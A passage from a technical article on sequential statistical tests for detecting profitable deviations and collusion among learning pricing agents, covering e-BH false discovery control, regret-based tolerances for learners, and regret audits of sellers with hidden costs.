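The proof is short. If e-BH rejects *R* hypotheses, each of them has a wealth *E* of at least *m*/(α*R*), so 1/*R* is at most α*E*/*m*. Each wrong rejection adds 1/*R* to the share of wrong rejections. Adding these up over the true null hypotheses gives

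$$\text{share of wrong rejections}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{\text{true nulls}}E .$$

The expected wealth of a true null is at most 1, so if $m_0$ of the *m* null hypotheses are true, the false discovery rate is at most $\alpha m_0/m$.

This argument doesn't require the processes to be independent, which matters in a game because they all use the same record of play. The original method for p-values requires either independence or a suitable form of positive dependence. Without either, its guarantee worsens by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m* for *m* hypotheses, which is about 4.7 for 60 hypotheses.

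Wang and Ramdas also allow unequal weights. In the pricing game, switching to High can never be profitable, so the monitor can divide its whole error budget between the two processes for Low. This lowers the threshold for each from 80 to 40.

### Why past peaks do not count

Gauthier and colleagues' corrected procedure stops all the processes at one common time and uses their wealth at that time, so a process that once reached 12 but has fallen back to 3 does not count as above 10. Their original version still counted such a process, which was convenient because the list of rejections could only grow. This was a mistake, and they thank their reviewers in the published paper for finding it.

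The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which needs each true null's wealth to average at most 1. This holds at any stopping time chosen without hindsight, but a monitor can identify a peak only afterwards, and the average peak can be far above 1. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives a counterexample with two true nulls whose wealths never rise in the same round. In the paper's simulation, applying e-BH to the peaks gave a false discovery rate of about 1.08α.

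That excess is small, but in general the false discovery rate for peaks is only guaranteed to be at most α times the same factor, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. With 60 hypotheses and α = 0.2, that limit is 94%.

The monitor may freeze processes at different times if it follows a rule that needs no hindsight. For example, it could stop betting on a process as soon as its wealth reaches 10. That process would keep its 10 but could never reach 20. Counting each process's peak wealth would give the monitor both the secured 10 and the chance of reaching 20.

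Tavyrikov and colleagues describe how to use peaks validly by shrinking them first. One option replaces each peak by its square root minus 1, so a process must peak at 121 to count as 10 and at 441 to count as 20. In their simulation with 200 hypotheses, shrinking the peaks appreciably reduced power.

Without this correction, the guarantee covers only one list of rejections, made at one time. The monitor may publish the list at the first alarm or wait until it contains ten rejections, but it may not merge lists from different rounds. Family-wise control allows merging because Ville's inequality covers every round at once. Once a process reaches *m*/α, its rejection stands even if the process later falls.

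A monitor that combines several sources of data must meet one more condition. In *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) consider two streams of fair coin tosses in which the second stream reveals the next toss of the first. A monitor bets half its wealth on heads in the first stream. After one toss, it makes the same bet again only if the second stream shows that the bet will win. Its average wealth is then 1.25 times its starting wealth, although the coin is fair.

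A regulator could face this problem if it combined markets whose data arrived at different times. Within one game, the monitor avoids it by using bets that are no better than fair given the whole record of play so far.

### How much time the procedure saves

Gauthier and colleagues compared e-BH with the family-wise test in the two-by-two game from their other simulations. Player 1 chose action 0 in 85% of rounds and Player 2 did so in 65%, and each could have gained about 0.03 a round by always choosing it. With four hypotheses and α = 0.2, the thresholds were 20 and 10, as in the example above. Over 300 runs, e-BH was on average 1.15 times as fast as the family-wise test.

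The e-BH test can never be slower than the test that requires one process to reach 20, because any process that reaches 20 triggers both. But it could not have been much faster here. If two processes grow at the same steady rate, cutting the threshold from 20 to 10 makes detection only log 20/log 10 = 1.3 times as fast. In practice the gain is smaller, because the slower process must also reach 10, and sometimes the faster one reaches 20 first.

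The saving is larger when many players could gain at once. In a second experiment, 20 players repeatedly played rock-paper-scissors, each against all the others. Each player's payoff was its average score against its 19 opponents, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Fifteen compliant players chose each action with equal probability, as the equilibrium requires. The other five were biased and chose Rock 60% of the time and Paper and Scissors 20% each.

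There were 60 hypotheses, so with α = 0.2 the family-wise threshold was 300. The researchers also tried a screening phase, in which the monitor only recorded payoff differences for 50 rounds. It then tested only the ten most promising hypotheses on later rounds. They ran 200 trials of 3,000 rounds each.

| Procedure | Hypotheses tested | Wealth needed to reject *k* together | Mean detection time |
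|---|---|---|---|
| Family-wise control | 60 | 300 for each, whatever *k* is | 2,025 rounds |
| False discovery control | 60 | 300/*k* | 1,248 rounds |
| Screening, then family-wise control | 10 | 50 for each, whatever *k* is | 1,438 rounds |
| Screening, then false discovery control | 10 | 50/*k* | 802 rounds |

Screening changes the length of the family-wise test by almost exactly the amount expected from the logarithm. Multiplying 2,025 rounds by log 50/log 300 and adding the 50 screening rounds gives 1,439 rounds.

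All four times are long because the monitor staked only 5% of its wealth in each round. With λ = 1, a single compliant player's process would reach 300 in roughly 135 rounds. The experiment is therefore more useful for comparing the procedures than for judging how long detection has to take.

Screening lowers the threshold only because the monitor selects hypotheses on one set of rounds and tests them on another. If it used the same rounds for both, it would have to run e-BH at α × 10/60 under Wang and Ramdas's rule, which would raise the threshold for a single rejection back to 300.

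Besides using 50 rounds, screening may lead the monitor to discard a deviation that really is profitable. In this experiment, the profitable deviations stood out clearly after 50 rounds. If the gap had been 0.01 with the same variation in payoffs, chance would have largely determined which hypotheses the monitor kept.

### Who is flagged and who deviated

Most of the alarms in the rock-paper-scissors experiment were for the 15 compliant players. Gauthier and colleagues call this correct behaviour, because the test is meant to detect players who could gain by deviating, not those who disturbed the equilibrium. Paper earns 0.7 on average against a biased player and 0.5 against a compliant one. A compliant player whose opponents included five biased players could therefore have earned 0.553 a round by always choosing Paper, instead of the 0.5 it did earn.

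The biased players could also have gained by playing Paper, but each had only four biased opponents, so its gap was 0.042 instead of 0.053. At the monitor's stake, a biased player's process takes about 2,750 rounds to reach 300, and a compliant player's takes about 2,190. There were also three times as many compliant players, so the monitor was likely to flag one of them first.

Average payoffs would not have identified the biased players either, because everyone earned 0.5 a round. The players' actions would have identified them quickly. A monitor that knew the equilibrium strategy and guessed the bias correctly could use the likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 20/0.2 = 100. On average, it would flag a given biased player within 35 rounds, and it would not tend to flag compliant players.

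In the pricing game, the flagged sellers are the ones taking part in the collusion. When both sellers post High, their wealth processes for deviating to Low grow at the same rate and cross the rejection threshold in the same round. With λ = 1 and α = 5%, e-BH rejects both hypotheses in round 11, when each wealth passes 40, while the family-wise test rejects them only in round 14. Neither test can ever flag a seller that always posts Low.

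This does not hold in every pricing game. In the three-price game described earlier, both sellers post a price of 2 in the best equilibrium. If Seller 2 raises its price to 3 and Seller 1 stays at 2, Seller 1 earns 1.700 a round but could earn 1.845 by also posting 3. The test would eventually flag Seller 1 for not raising its price too.

The process that raised the alarm distinguishes the two cases. Seller 1 triggers the process for a higher price, whereas a seller that keeps prices up by not undercutting triggers the process for a lower price.

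### Which error rate to use

A regulator deciding whether to open an inquiry may only need to know whether any player could gain by deviating. The quickest of these tests for that purpose averages all the wealths and raises an alarm when the average reaches 1/α. Like the earlier mixtures of bets, the average is a wealth process, so the false alarm rate is still at most α.

Tavyrikov and colleagues note, for two hypotheses, that averaging rejects whenever e-BH does. This holds for any number of hypotheses, because *k* wealths of at least *m*/(*k*α) add up to at least *m*/α. In the rock-paper-scissors game, averaging would reject after roughly 1,050 rounds, compared with 1,248 for e-BH, but it does not show which players could gain.

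False discovery control suits the next stage, when investigators need a list of leads and can accept following up some that prove false. In practice, the list may contain a smaller share of false leads than α allows, because *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH's false discovery rate is often much lower than its target.

Controlling the false discovery rate is a poor basis for sanctions, because the evidence needed against one player depends on how many other hypotheses the monitor rejects. With 60 hypotheses and α = 0.2, rejecting a hypothesis requires its process to reach a wealth of 300 if it is the only one rejected, but only 15 if it is one of 20. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 300 by luck to 0.3%, but the limit for 15 is 6.7%. A player who could not have gained by deviating is therefore at greater risk of being wrongly flagged when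 many others could have gained.

When test results could lead to sanctions, a monitor should control the family-wise error rate and set α well below 0.2. Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.01 would raise the threshold for 60 hypotheses from 300 to 6,000, but detection would take only about 1.5 times as long.

Sanctioning a player also requires evidence about that player's own conduct, because even a perfectly reliable payoff test would flag the compliant players. Comparing actions with a known strategy provides some of that evidence, but *Strategic Testing in Games* shows that purely statistical comparisons can miss or overstate the departures that matter strategically. It proposes an audit for two-player games that fixes the rate at which an honest player may be accused and limits how far the winnings it accepts can exceed what an honest player would expect.

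## Keeping the test valid when the agents are still learning

Gauthier and colleagues prove the payoff test's false alarm guarantee only for the case where each round's play is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They call such stationarity assumptions "unrealistic" for systems of learning agents. For example, a seller that earned little with High yesterday posts it less often today, so the distribution of its play changes.

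### What the false alarm guarantee needs

Their proof uses independence in a single step, to conclude that a bet which is no better than fair on average is also no better than fair given past play. The monitor can simply assume the conclusion instead. For every round *t* and every alternative action,

$$\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid \text{rounds } 1,\dots,t-1]\;\ge\;0 ,$$

where *X* is again the player's payoff minus what the alternative would have earned. In words, no deviation is profitable on average in the next round, given everything that has happened so far. The expected value of 1 − λ*X* is then at most 1 given the past, wealth is a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies as before.

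Play can change a great deal and still meet this condition. In the two-by-two game from Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, both players do better when their choices match. Suppose they switch between both choosing 0 and both choosing 1, by a rule that depends on past play. The rounds are neither independent nor identically distributed, but a player that deviated alone would lose between 0.2 and 0.6 in any round, so no bet ever gains.

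The bounds on detection time need stronger assumptions because they rely on Wald's identity, which assumes independent, identically distributed rounds. The same bounds still hold if the alternative's expected gain is at least η in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, because the optional-stopping argument that Gauthier and colleagues use for stochastic games then replaces Wald's identity. Sellers that collude only occasionally, or that start colluding after a long competitive period, do not meet this condition.

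Screening, in which the monitor picks the most promising hypotheses in the first 50 rounds and tests only those afterwards, also needs more than the weaker condition. Gauthier and colleagues justify it by the independence of the two stretches of play. Without independence, the false alarm rate is still controlled, because the later bets are conditioned on past play, which includes the screening rounds. But screening may no longer make the test faster, because the deviation that looks best while the agents are still experimenting may not be the one that matters later, and the monitor will have discarded the others.

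Capitaine and colleagues' test against an agreed strategy has the same split. Its false alarm guarantee covers the whole game, but they prove fast detection only for a player who switches to one fixed strategy and keeps to it. Their second test compares action frequencies with the agreed ones in separate batches of rounds, and it limits what a player can gain from any deviation, however it varies. However, every batch brings a new chance of a false alarm. With two players, two actions, batches of 2,000 rounds and a permitted difference of 0.1 in total, their formula puts that chance at no more than 0.04%. In an endless game, even a chance this small makes a false alarm certain eventually.

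### Why honest learners break the condition

Learners have to explore. In the pricing game, every exploratory High adds evidence against the null, and no later round can cancel it, because *X* is never positive for the deviation to Low. With λ = 1 and a threshold of 80, seventeen High prices against a rival that posts Low are enough to trigger an alarm. A seller that explores in 1% of rounds reaches seventeen after about 1,700 rounds. Staking 5% of wealth raises the number required to 295, which only delays the alarm to about round 29,500.

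The number of rounds the seller takes to post seventeen High prices depends heavily on how quickly its exploration fades. It takes about 85 rounds if the seller explores in round *t* with probability 1/√*t*, but more than 13 million if the probability is 1/*t*.

Learners also break the condition because they reach equilibrium only on average over time. In matching pennies, two learners tend to cycle around the equilibrium. At almost any moment, one of them favours heads or tails and the other could profit from that in the next round, even though their long-run frequencies can be close to 50/50.

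Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, separate these two ideas for weather and sports forecasts. The strong null is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other in every round, given the past, and the weak null is that it is at least as good on average over time. Rejecting the strong null shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point, which is rarely informative. They therefore build an e-process for the weak null that assumes nothing about how forecasts and outcomes change. Using it, they find that Las Vegas betting odds beat the website FiveThirtyEight over ten seasons of baseball.

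The payoff bet has the same robustness if the monitor never changes λ. Let $m_t$ be the expected value of $X_t$ given the past. Dividing each round's factor 1 − λ$X_t$ by 1 − λ$m_t$ gives an exactly fair bet. Since 1 − *x* is never above $e^{-x}$, the product of the divisors is at most

$$e^{-\lambda(m_1+\cdots+m_t)} ,$$

and this is at most 1 as long as the expected gains from deviating have not added up to more than zero. The monitor's wealth then never exceeds that of a gambler making fair bets, so Ville's inequality still holds. The same is true of a mixture of fixed stakes.

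If the monitor adjusts its stake λ as it goes, an alarm does not show that the player would have gained by always playing the alternative. Suppose the alternative would earn 0.5 less than the player's actual choice in odd rounds and 0.5 more in even ones. A monitor with a fixed stake of λ = 0.5 loses about 6% of its wealth over each pair of rounds. One that adapts to the pattern and bets the same stake only in even rounds gains 25% with each bet and raises an alarm in round 40, even though the player would have gained nothing by always playing the alternative. Against learners, a monitor should therefore choose its stakes in advance.

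### Wealth cannot outrun regret

Fixed stakes deal with gains and losses that cancel, but a learner's do not cancel completely. Its mistakes leave it with some positive regret, and the monitor needs to know how much regret it takes to cause an alarm. Because log(1 − λ*X*) is at most −λ*X*, adding up the rounds gives

$$\log W_t\;\le\;-\lambda\sum_{s=1}^{t}X_s\;=\;\lambda R_t ,$$

where $R_t$ is the player's regret against that particular alternative. Wealth can reach *b* only if $R_t$ is at least log *b*/λ. This is plain arithmetic about the record and requires no assumption about how the agents behave. With λ = 0.05 and *b* = 80, no alarm can come before regret reaches about 88.

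Hedge, a textbook learning algorithm, chooses each action with probability proportional to a weight that grows exponentially with the payoff the action would have earned so far. With two actions and a known number of rounds *T*, its expected regret is at most $\sqrt{(T\ln 2)/2}$, or about 0.589√*T*, whatever the other players do. That bound stays below 88 for about 22,000 rounds, or far fewer if the stakes are larger.

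| Bet (threshold 80) | Regret needed for an alarm | Rounds for which Hedge's bound stays below it |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05 | 88 | 22,000 |
| λ = 0.4 | 11 | 350 |
| Uniform mixture | 6.2 | 110 |
| λ = 1 | 4.4 | 55 |

The uniform mixture does badly against learners because it includes the largest bets. Averaging $e^{\lambda R}$ over all λ between 0 and 1 gives a limit on wealth of $(e^{R}-1)/R$, which passes 80 at a regret $R$ of only 6.2. The mixture therefore lacks most of the protection that a small stake provides.

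Hedge's bound applies to expected regret, averaged over the learner's random choices, so bad luck in those choices can push actual regret above the bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the excess in each of the four processes stays below 1.48√*T* throughout with 98.75% probability. A monitor who wants 95% confidence that none of the four raises an alarm must add this to 0.589√*T*, which cuts the safe period for λ = 0.05 from 22,000 rounds to about 1,800.

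These are worst cases over all games, and regret is lower in the pricing game. Suppose both sellers run Hedge tuned for 22,000 rounds. Each starts by posting High half the time and gradually stops. Each seller's expected regret levels off at about 44, so with λ = 0.05 the monitor's wealth stays around 9 or lower. With λ = 1, the same honest seller would trigger an alarm after about 30 rounds.

A seller that sees only its own sales learns more slowly. Exp3, the standard algorithm for that situation, has a regret bound of about 1.67√*T* with two actions, nearly three times Hedge's.

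### Choosing the tolerance

With a tolerance of ε a round, the inequality becomes

$$\log W_t\;\le\;\lambda\,(R_t-\varepsilon t).$$

If the learner's regret never exceeds *c*√*t*, the right-hand side is at most λ(*c*√*t* − ε*t*). This is largest when √*t* = *c*/(2ε), where it equals λ*c*²/(4ε). An alarm is therefore impossible if that value is below log *b*, which means

$$\varepsilon\;>\;\frac{\lambda c^2}{4\log b}.$$

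A version of Hedge that is not given the length of the game in advance has a regret bound of roughly 1.2√*t*. For *c* = 1.2, λ = 0.4 and *b* = 80, the formula gives 0.033, so 0.04 is safe. The risk is highest in round 225, when wealth could reach 37.

Here *c*√*t* must bound the regret in the recorded play. If it bounds only expected regret, the monitor can restore the original error rate by multiplying the threshold by $e^{\lambda c^2/(4\varepsilon)}$, by the fair-bet argument above. In the example the factor is 37, which raises the threshold from 80 to about 2,900. For two sellers that always post High, this delays the alarm from round 33 to round 60.

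The tolerance lets some collusion go undetected, however long the sellers are observed. Two sellers that post High together in every tenth round and Low otherwise have a gap of exactly 0.04, so the test never flags them. They earn 0.33 a round, a tenth more than in competition. The Q-learning sellers in Hartline and colleagues' simulations, whose regret was at most 0.01 a round, would pass too.

A smaller stake needs less tolerance. With λ = 0.05, the formula gives a tolerance of 0.004. A monitor that sets it to 0.005 catches the every-tenth-round scheme after about 2,500 rounds and sellers that always post High after 225. The choice of stake depends on whether the monitor is more worried about blatant collusion or the mild, lasting kind.

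The monitor also needs a value for *c*. If the seller discloses which algorithm it runs, the monitor can take *c* from that algorithm's published guarantee. A regulator could instead fix *c* as a standard that every seller's program must meet, and the test would then check compliance with that standard rather than whether the seller is learning honestly. If payoffs are hidden, the monitor has to estimate regret first, which adds estimation error.

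### When regret forces an alarm

The inequality shows that low regret prevents an alarm, but not that high regret causes one. Orabona and Jun (2021) provide the missing result in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*. They study confidence intervals for an average, assuming only that its expected value given the past stays the same. The relevant result is a statement about betting that holds for any sequence of outcomes.

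They spread the initial wealth over fixed stakes in both directions, with extra weight on the extremes. After *t* rounds, the log wealth of this mixture is at most about ½ log(π*t*) below that of the best single stake chosen in hindsight. They also bound the best stake from below. In the notation of the payoff test, if *V* is the sum of the squared payoff differences, the two results together give

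$$\log W_t\;\ge\;\frac{R_t^2}{2V+\tfrac43R_t}-\tfrac12\log(\pi t)$$

approximately, for positive regret. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so *V* is at most *t*, and a regret well above √(*t* log *t*) must push wealth over any fixed threshold. After 10,000 rounds with a threshold of 80, a regret of 444, or 0.044 a round, guarantees that the alarm has sounded. For the uniform mixture on stakes between 0 and 1, a similar argument gives a deduction of log(*t* + 1), which raises the figure to about 530.

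When agents learn, this guarantee is the natural replacement for the bounds on detection time, because it holds whether the regret built up steadily or in bursts.

An honest learner with *c* = 1.2 may have a regret of 120 by then, and whether that triggers an alarm depends on *V*. If payoff differences swing between −1 and +1 in every round, even the best fixed stake would only have doubled its money, which is too little for an alarm. If the regret comes from 400 exploratory High prices that each lowered the payoff by 0.3, *V* is only 36 and the alarm is certain. Exploration in games like the pricing game is therefore much more likely to cause a false alarm than ordinary swings in payoff differences are.

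Orabona and Jun also analyse a mixture that puts more money on very small stakes. This lowers the critical regret to the order of √(*t* log log *t*). No valid test can achieve a lower order, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that chance alone produces regret of that size again and again.

### Burn-in, constant tolerance and shrinking tolerance

The simplest way to excuse early mistakes is a burn-in period, in which the monitor ignores the first rounds and starts with a wealth of 1 afterwards. This works when most of the learning happens early. *AI-Farol* (2026) simulates customers who decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, while the bars learn too. In one representative run, a no-regret customer's average regret against three of four types of bar was between about 0.2 and 0.5 at round 50 and between 0.03 and 0.08 at round 300. Multiplying by the number of rounds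 gives a total regret of roughly 10 to 25 at both points, so nearly all of it came from the first 50 rounds. In the pricing game, the Hedge seller whose regret levels off at 44 incurs only about 0.5 of it after round 1,000.

Discarding early rounds as burn-in gives no general guarantee, because a learner's regret bound applies from the first round, not from when monitoring starts. Suppose action A earns 1 and action B nothing for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap. The Hedge algorithm keeps choosing A for most of the next 1,000 rounds, since A still has the higher total. Over all 2,000 rounds it has hardly any regret, but a monitor that started in round 1,001 would record a regret of nearly 1,000 and flag the learner even though it had met its guarantee. Burn-in also doesn't help with a seller that never stops exploring.

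A constant tolerance allows for permanent exploration that loses less than ε a round, but it also permits equally mild collusion forever. The monitor can avoid this by shrinking the tolerance over time. If it allows *c*(√*t* − √(*t* − 1)) in round *t*, roughly *c*/(2√*t*), the allowances add up to *c*√*t*. A learner whose regret stays within *c*√*t* then never raises the monitor's wealth above 1. If its regret stays within that limit only in expectation, the same threshold still keeps the false alarm rate for each process to at most 1/*b*.

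The table compares these methods in the pricing game with λ = 0.4 and, except where stated, a threshold of 80.

| Method | Alarm if both always post High | Alarm if both post High every tenth round | Overall false alarm rate for learners with expected regret up to 1.2√*t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | Round 30 | Round 300 | No guarantee |
| Burn-in of 1,000 rounds | Round 1,030 | Round 1,300 | No guarantee |
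| Constant tolerance of 0.04, threshold 2,900 | Round 60 | Never | About 5% at most |
| Shrinking tolerance with *c* = 1.2 | Round 51 | About round 1,600 | 5% at most |

The shrinking tolerance is the best of these if the agents' regret vanishes. It suits the Q-learning sellers less well, because a steady regret of 0.01 a round exceeds the total allowance only after 14,400 rounds, and a regret of 0.001 only after 1.44 million. The shrinking tolerance will also eventually flag any seller that keeps exploring at a constant rate, as many firms sensibly do when demand shifts. For them, the monitor can add a small constant tolerance to the shrinking one and accept that it will miss collusion that produces less regret than that constant.

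### The assumptions and their failures

A monitor can check most of these assumptions against the record while the test is running.

| Assumption | What fails without it | How the failure shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Given the past, no deviation gains more than the tolerance on average in the next round | The basic false alarm guarantee | Wealth climbs early and levels off as exploratory actions become rare |
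| The monitor fixes its stakes in advance | Protection for learners that reach equilibrium only on average | Wealth rises with adjusted stakes but stays flat with a fixed stake on the same record |
| Regret stays within *c*√*t* | The guarantee behind the chosen tolerance | Regret divided by √*t* keeps rising instead of settling below *c* |
| Exploration fades | The case for burn-in or a purely shrinking tolerance | Costly actions keep appearing at a steady rate, with no link to the rival's prices |
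| The deviation gains at least η in every round, given the past | The bounds on average detection time | Regret grows in bursts, and wealth rises and falls in long waves |
| Early rounds resemble later ones | The speed gained by screening | The largest regrets after screening belong to actions that the monitor discarded |
| Collusion is present from the start | Prompt detection | Wealth has sunk far below 1 by the time regret begins to grow |

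## Testing when payoffs and costs are hidden

A regulator watching a shop usually lacks the payoff table that the payoff test requires. The regulator may learn that the shop sold to 34% of customers at a price of 0.60, but not what each unit cost the shop or how many customers would have bought at 0.50.

Hartline and colleagues designed their 2024 audit for cases where payoffs and costs are hidden. It examines one seller at a time and needs no data on the seller's rivals. It estimates the seller's calibrated regret because a seller can price collusively and still have no ordinary regret.

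### Estimating demand at other prices

Suppose the seller can choose among *k* prices. In each round its program gives every price a probability, draws one price and posts it. The seller logs the probabilities $\pi_t$, the posted price $p_t$ and the resulting demand $x_t(p_t)$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The regulator has to trust that the program drew the price from the logged probabilities. Hartline and colleagues suggest that the seller commit cryptographically to drawing it that way.

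Because the program draws its prices at random, the log works like a series of small experiments. The regulator estimates the demand at each price *p* by

$$\tilde x_t(p)=\begin{cases}x_t(p)/\pi_t(p) & \text{if the seller posted } p,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the seller posts 0.60 with probability 0.95 and 0.50 with probability 0.05, and would sell to 44% of customers at 0.50. In a round where it posts 0.50, the estimate for that price is 0.44/0.05 = 8.8. In all other rounds, the estimate is zero. Each estimate is far off, but the average is 0.05 × 8.8 = 0.44, the correct value.

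With these estimates the regulator can calculate what the seller would have gained by replacing one price with another. For each price the seller used, the regulator takes the best replacement, and then it adds up the gains:

$$\tilde R(c)=\sum_{p}\max_{q}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(p)\big[(q-c)\,\tilde x_t(q)-(p-c)\,\tilde x_t(p)\big].$$

The result still depends on the seller's unit cost *c*. If the seller sells to 34% of customers at 0.60 and 44% at 0.50, cutting its price from 0.60 to 0.50 would raise its profit by 0.44(0.50 − *c*) − 0.34(0.60 − *c*) = 0.016 − 0.1*c* a round. At a unit cost of 0.1, the seller forgoes 0.006 a round by charging 0.60. At any unit cost above 0.16, the cut would reduce its profit.

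The regulator knows only a range for the seller's cost, so it uses the cost $c$ in that range that minimizes the estimated regret $\tilde R(c)$. This cost is easy to find because $\tilde R(c)$ is convex and piecewise linear. Nekipelov and colleagues had earlier used a similar method to infer what advertisers were willing to pay, but they assumed that the analyst could see what every alternative bid would have achieved. The audit assumes that the seller's cost stays the same throughout.

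### The margin and the pass rule

The estimates are noisy, so the regulator adds a margin

$$\delta=\frac{k\bar p}{T}\sqrt{2\log\!\Big(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\frac{1}{\min_p\pi_t(p)}+1\Big)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the highest price and α the error rate. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus δ is at most 2*r*, where *r* is the target regret.

The margin comes from Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of errors can drift from zero when each error averages zero given the past and has a known maximum size. Dividing by a small probability magnifies the errors, so the maximum depends on the probability of the seller's least likely price. The regulator must cover *k*² pairs of prices and check each pair only at the two ends of the cost range, because the errors are linear in the cost. This gives the 2*k*² in the logarithm.

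This rule puts the burden of proof on the seller. A seller that rarely experiments has a large margin of error and fails the audit, however competitive its prices are, whereas a lack of evidence in the payoff test raises no alarm.

Hartline and colleagues give the number of rounds needed as

$$T=2\log\!\Big(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac1{\underline\pi}+1\Big)^2,$$

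where $\underline\pi$ is the lowest probability that the seller ever gives to a price. By then, a seller whose true regret is at most *r* should pass with probability at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost should fail with the same probability. With five prices, a top price of 1, a target of 0.1, a minimum probability of 0.01 and α = 5%, the formula gives 352 million rounds.

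The figure of 352 million rounds is too low by a factor of four. After that many rounds the margin is exactly 0.1, so a seller passes only if its estimated regret is at most 0.1, and a seller whose true regret is 0.1 may well fail. The proof requires a margin of at most half the target, which takes 1.41 billion rounds, or about 45 years for a seller that changes its price every second.

Much of this time is due to Azuma's inequality, which assumes the error in every round could be about 100. Errors that large occur only when the seller posts a price it had a 1% chance of choosing. Freedman's inequality, which also uses the variance of the errors, would reduce the requirement to about 14 million rounds.

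A seller whose program explores too little can add exploration. With probability $k\underline\pi$, here 5%, the seller posts a price chosen uniformly at random, and otherwise it follows its program. This can raise its regret by as much as 0.05, which is half the target, so the program itself must keep its regret below 0.05 for the guarantee to apply. The result assumes that the program performs equally well when it is not used in randomly chosen rounds. Exploring less adds less regret but lengthens the audit. If the minimum probability is 0.001, the added regret is at most 0.005, but the audit takes almost a hundred times as many rounds.

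### Prices the seller never posts

A shop may charge 2.99 but never 3.00, or know from experience that some prices are hopeless. To pass the 2024 audit, it must still post those prices sometimes, because the audit's margin of error is infinite if any price has zero probability of being posted. Hartline and colleagues removed this requirement in 2025.

They first show that regret cannot always be estimated when some prices never appear in the log. Suppose a seller can charge 0.40, 0.50 or 0.60 but always charges 0.50, and sells to 40% of customers. If all of those buyers would also have paid 0.60, the seller forgoes 0.04 a round by not raising its price. If none of them would have, raising the price to 0.60 would have lost every sale. The log is the same in both cases, so no estimator can be right in both.

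The 2025 audit therefore uses pessimistic regret, the highest regret compatible with the log, assuming that demand never rises with price. Demand at 0.60 can then be at most 40%, the demand at the next lower price the seller posted. The seller posted no price below 0.40, so demand at 0.40 could be as high as 100%. At a cost of *c*, switching to 0.40 could gain the seller up to 0.2 − 0.6*c*, and switching to 0.60 could gain it up to 0.04 whatever its cost. Its pessimistic regret is therefore 0.04 even at the most favourable cost, although it may already be charging the best price. To lower that figure, it has to try 0.60 occasionally.

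Hartline and colleagues prove that any estimator that does not understate regret in the long run must give an estimate at least as high as the pessimistic regret, and that their own estimate is approximately no higher. An audit that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret therefore cannot use a more lenient estimate than the pessimistic regret for sellers with missing prices.

The margin now depends only on the probabilities of the prices the seller uses. If the seller divides its rounds evenly between two of its five prices, the number of rounds required falls from 1.41 billion to 1.24 million. But the seller benefits only if demand at those two prices limits demand at the other three tightly enough to keep its pessimistic regret low.

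Sellers may also be unable or unwilling to hand over their price probabilities. If a program changes them very slowly, the regulator can estimate them from how often each price appears within a short period. With five prices and a million rounds, even if no probability moves by more than one in a million per round, the estimates are guaranteed to be accurate only to within about 0.04, which is too imprecise for a price with a probability of 0.01. Hartline and colleagues leave open how a regulator could check from the data that the probabilities change slowly.

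### High prices that look like high costs

Unknown costs create a more serious problem. The Q-learning sellers in Hartline and colleagues' simulations mostly charged 0.60 and 0.65, which was too high for their costs of 0.1 and 0.2. A regulator that did not know Seller 1's cost would ask whether some cost could justify charging 0.60 against a rival at 0.65. The answers below are calculated from the demand in this market, with prices in steps of 0.05.

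| Assumed cost of Seller 1 | Its best price against 0.65 | Payoff forgone per round by charging 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the true cost) | 0.50 | 0.0061 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.0031 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.0006 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.0019 |

Any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31 makes 0.60 the best available price. Even a regulator that assumed the cost was at most 0.20 would find almost no regret.

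The simulated audits show the same pattern. In each of 100 runs, the sellers chose among 19 prices for a million rounds and explored in 1% of them. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. Excluding the regret caused by exploration, regret persisted at the true cost in longer runs but vanished at a cost of 0.3.

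The programs were given their true cost and still found prices that a competitive seller with higher costs would charge. Hartline and colleagues conclude that a regulator working with a wide range of possible costs has to investigate which costs are reasonable in that market. In US antitrust law, this means moving from a per se rule, which condemns a practice without further inquiry, to the rule of reason, which weighs its circumstances. They also suggest requiring suppliers of pricing software to log the cost that each client enters.

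The simulation compares estimated regret with the threshold but leaves out the margin. At α = 5%, the margin after a million rounds would be about 150, although no seller can earn more than 1 per round. Under the full pass rule, all of these sellers would fail, as would a perfectly competitive seller that explored as little. With a target regret of 0.006, the margin would become small enough only after about 2.5 quadrillion rounds. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the large data requirement limits the audit to online markets with very frequent transactions, but even those markets would not provide enough data to test for differences this small.

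### Inferring demand from prices alone

Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, propose a test that needs neither random prices nor sales figures. The regulator sees both sellers' prices and a common shock to demand, such as a change in the weather. It assumes a form for demand, linear in their experiments, but does not know the coefficients.

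Competing sellers do not have to be exactly at equilibrium. In each round they miss it by a random gap ε, defined by

$$\sum_i m_i(p)\,(p_i'-p_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon\quad\text{for all allowed prices } p_i',$$

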